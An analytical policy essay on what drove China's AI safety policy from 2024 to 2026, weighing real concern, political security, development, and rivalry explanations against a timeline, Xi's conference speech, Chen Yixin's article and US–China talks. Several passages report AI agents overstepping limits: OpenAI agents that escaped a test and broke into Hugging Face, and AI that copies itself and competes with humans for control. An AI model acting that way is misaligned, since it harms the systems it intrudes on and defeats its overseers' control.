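In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire predicts that Beijing will not negotiate on AI safety in good faith. The 2024 talks in Geneva give this some support. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans brought technical experts, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. But even if Beijing negotiates in bad faith, it could still be sincere about regulating AI at home. McGuire also wants Washington to use export controls for "maximum pressure", a policy that is easier to defend if China can't be trusted.

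The suspicion is mutual. A social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another way to contain China's technological rise.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Documents | Binding force | Enforcement | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real concern | More precise risks and tests | Voluntary ideas become mandatory | Officials test dangerous abilities | Years of frameworks without a binding test |
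| Political security | Threats to the party come first | Content duties stay the strictest | Penalties mainly for content | Officials block a politically compliant model because it is dangerous |
| Undecided | Broad warnings and vague terms | Mostly voluntary until an incident forces a choice | Sporadic | Detailed frontier duties without such an incident |
| Development first | Adoption targets more precise than safety goals | Few limits on building models | Lenient toward leading developers | Officials impose a costly delay on a leading developer |
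| Diplomacy and rivalry | Safety language peaks around summits | Little effect at home | Little, except against foreign technology | New domestic safety duties while talks are frozen |

The duties on emotional dependence in the companion rules are evidence against a strict version of the political security view. They are weaker evidence against Lee's view, because Lee's idea of control includes social order.

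The record on frontier risk fits several explanations. The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* quotes technology analyst Poe Zhao, who notes that version 3.0 of the framework asks developers to check safety during training but gives outside evaluators no enforceable right of access. This is consistent with the policy being sincere but unfinished, but also with it being mostly talk.

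A government-imposed delay to a model's release would be stronger evidence that officials prioritize safety. In 2023, Chinese companies held back chatbots for months while the CAC finished its generative AI rules, so officials will accept commercial losses when they care enough about an issue. They don't appear to have imposed a similar delay because of a model's dangerous abilities. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3 by two weeks, but that seems to have been the company's own choice.

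### Which events could have caused the change?

The order of events rules out some causes, though it can't prove any.

| Date | Possible cause | Chinese policy |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | US–China talks in Geneva | |
| September 2024 | | Framework 1.0 names loss of control |
| Late 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3 | |
| September 2025 | | Framework 2.0 adds open-weight risks |
| March 2026 | | TC260 forms its AI safety group |
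| About April 2026 | Anthropic briefs officials on Claude Mythos | |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi agree on AI talks | Opinions on agents, a week earlier |
| July 2026 | Xi's conference speech; Hugging Face intrusion | Plan for a mandatory agent standard |
| 13–14 September 2026 | Chen Yixin's article | Framework 3.0, a day later |

More capable models, including Chinese ones, are the best-supported cause. When the CAC announced version 2.0, it attributed the update to AI's rapid advance over the previous year. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) gives a similar explanation. The details also fit, since DeepSeek released its cheap open-weight V3 in late 2024 and TC260 added its warnings about open-weight models the following September. Official explanations can leave things out, but this one is plausible.

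Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, came too late to explain how the concern began. About 19 months earlier, TC260 had written about AI that copies itself and competes with humans for control. Mythos may have made the concern more urgent. Sheehan heard that some Chinese officials dismissed it as just another cyber problem, while others seemed shaken. Mythos also had an indirect effect through Washington. According to Gewirtz, it led the Trump administration to take AI safety more seriously, and Sheehan had the impression that the American side then pushed to discuss the subject at the May summit.

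The effect of the July intrusion, in which OpenAI agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, is harder to assess. China had approved the agent standard project by the end of that month, but officials had been warning about OpenClaw since February, so preparation had probably begun before the intrusion. The intrusion better explains CAC official Wang Lihong's 1 September warning about escaped models.

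The incident gave officials a reason to restrain agents, but Chinese companies took it as an argument for open weights. Hugging Face had investigated the incident with Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 after finding more restricted American models less useful.

### Xi at the World AI Conference

In his first speech at the World AI Conference, in July 2026, Xi said the world must keep AI under human control but opposed stretching the concept of national security too far. Trivium China's *Regulating open source* (2026) reports that he called for new laws and risk-monitoring systems and reaffirmed China's commitment to open source. A leading safety researcher at the conference joked to Triolo that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me".

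Two weeks after the speech, the NDRC promised to speed up work on an AI law. Xi may have added urgency, but he didn't start that work, since a vice justice minister had already called such legislation a priority in May. OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face intrusion can't explain what Xi said either, because it became public only after the speech.

The conference also had a diplomatic purpose. The day before it opened, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai and has no major Western democracy among its members. Graylin thinks China intends the organisation to compete with Western influence, but its programme of training and access to computing could still complement the United Nations' work.

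### Chen Yixin's article

Chen, the minister of state security, published an article on AI risk in the CAC's journal on 13 September 2026. The first of the six risks he listed was to political security. He warned that hostile forces could use deepfakes and automated accounts to stir up division, and that a convincing fake of a senior leader could set off unrest.

The second risk Chen named was cyberattack. Stan (2026) notes in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* that Chen singled out Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as dangers to China's critical infrastructure but gave no example of an attack. This is the clearest sign that foreign models have changed how senior Chinese officials talk about AI, though it doesn't show that they changed a rule.

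The article supports the political security explanation and, to some extent, the rivalry explanation. According to The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes*, Chen also warned of foreign spying and of leading AI countries that invoke national security to impose technology controls. Lee summarises his remedies as stronger party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better risk monitoring and more domestic technology. He didn't propose slowing down. In Cowhig's translation, innovation is the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement".

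Chen's job partly explains this, since a state security minister would be expected to write about hostile forces first. His article came out only a day before version 3.0 of the framework, so it is very unlikely to have prompted that document. It appeared a day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, but there is no sign that Chen coordinated the timing or was replying to him.

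### The US–China dialogue

Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* explains that the May 2026 agreement was meant to end a two-year freeze in official talks on AI safety. TC260 published the first two versions of its framework during that freeze, which is evidence against the view that official talks were the main motive. But unofficial contacts continued, and Tsinghua's security center and Brookings had met 14 times on AI since October 2019, so American ideas could still reach Chinese experts.

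After the September summit in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about incidents. Neither government agreed to slow anything down. The dialogue's next meeting was due by November, but it is unconfirmed whether it took place on time.

The dialogue could influence later rules, for example if the two countries agreed on what counts as a serious incident. So far, the evidence mainly shows China using its domestic policy in diplomacy. The foreign ministry spokesperson who cited the new framework in September also argued that the United Nations should play the main role in governing AI, according to ETV Bharat.

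### What published texts can show about intent

Most of these explanations infer motives from public documents, which is risky. A Chinese policy text often has several authors who want different things, and a vague phrase may be the only wording they could all accept. The order of a list may reflect political convention as much as urgency. Officials also write for foreign readers, companies and their own superiors, so a sentence about human control can serve several purposes.

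Developers' silence about safety is also hard to interpret. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks without publishing the results, so outsiders may underestimate how much some developers worry. But developers that publish nothing could just as easily be doing nothing. Schaefer expects that China would restrict information after a serious AI incident, as it did with COVID-19. If so, outsiders might have the most trouble studying the kind of event most likely to change policy.
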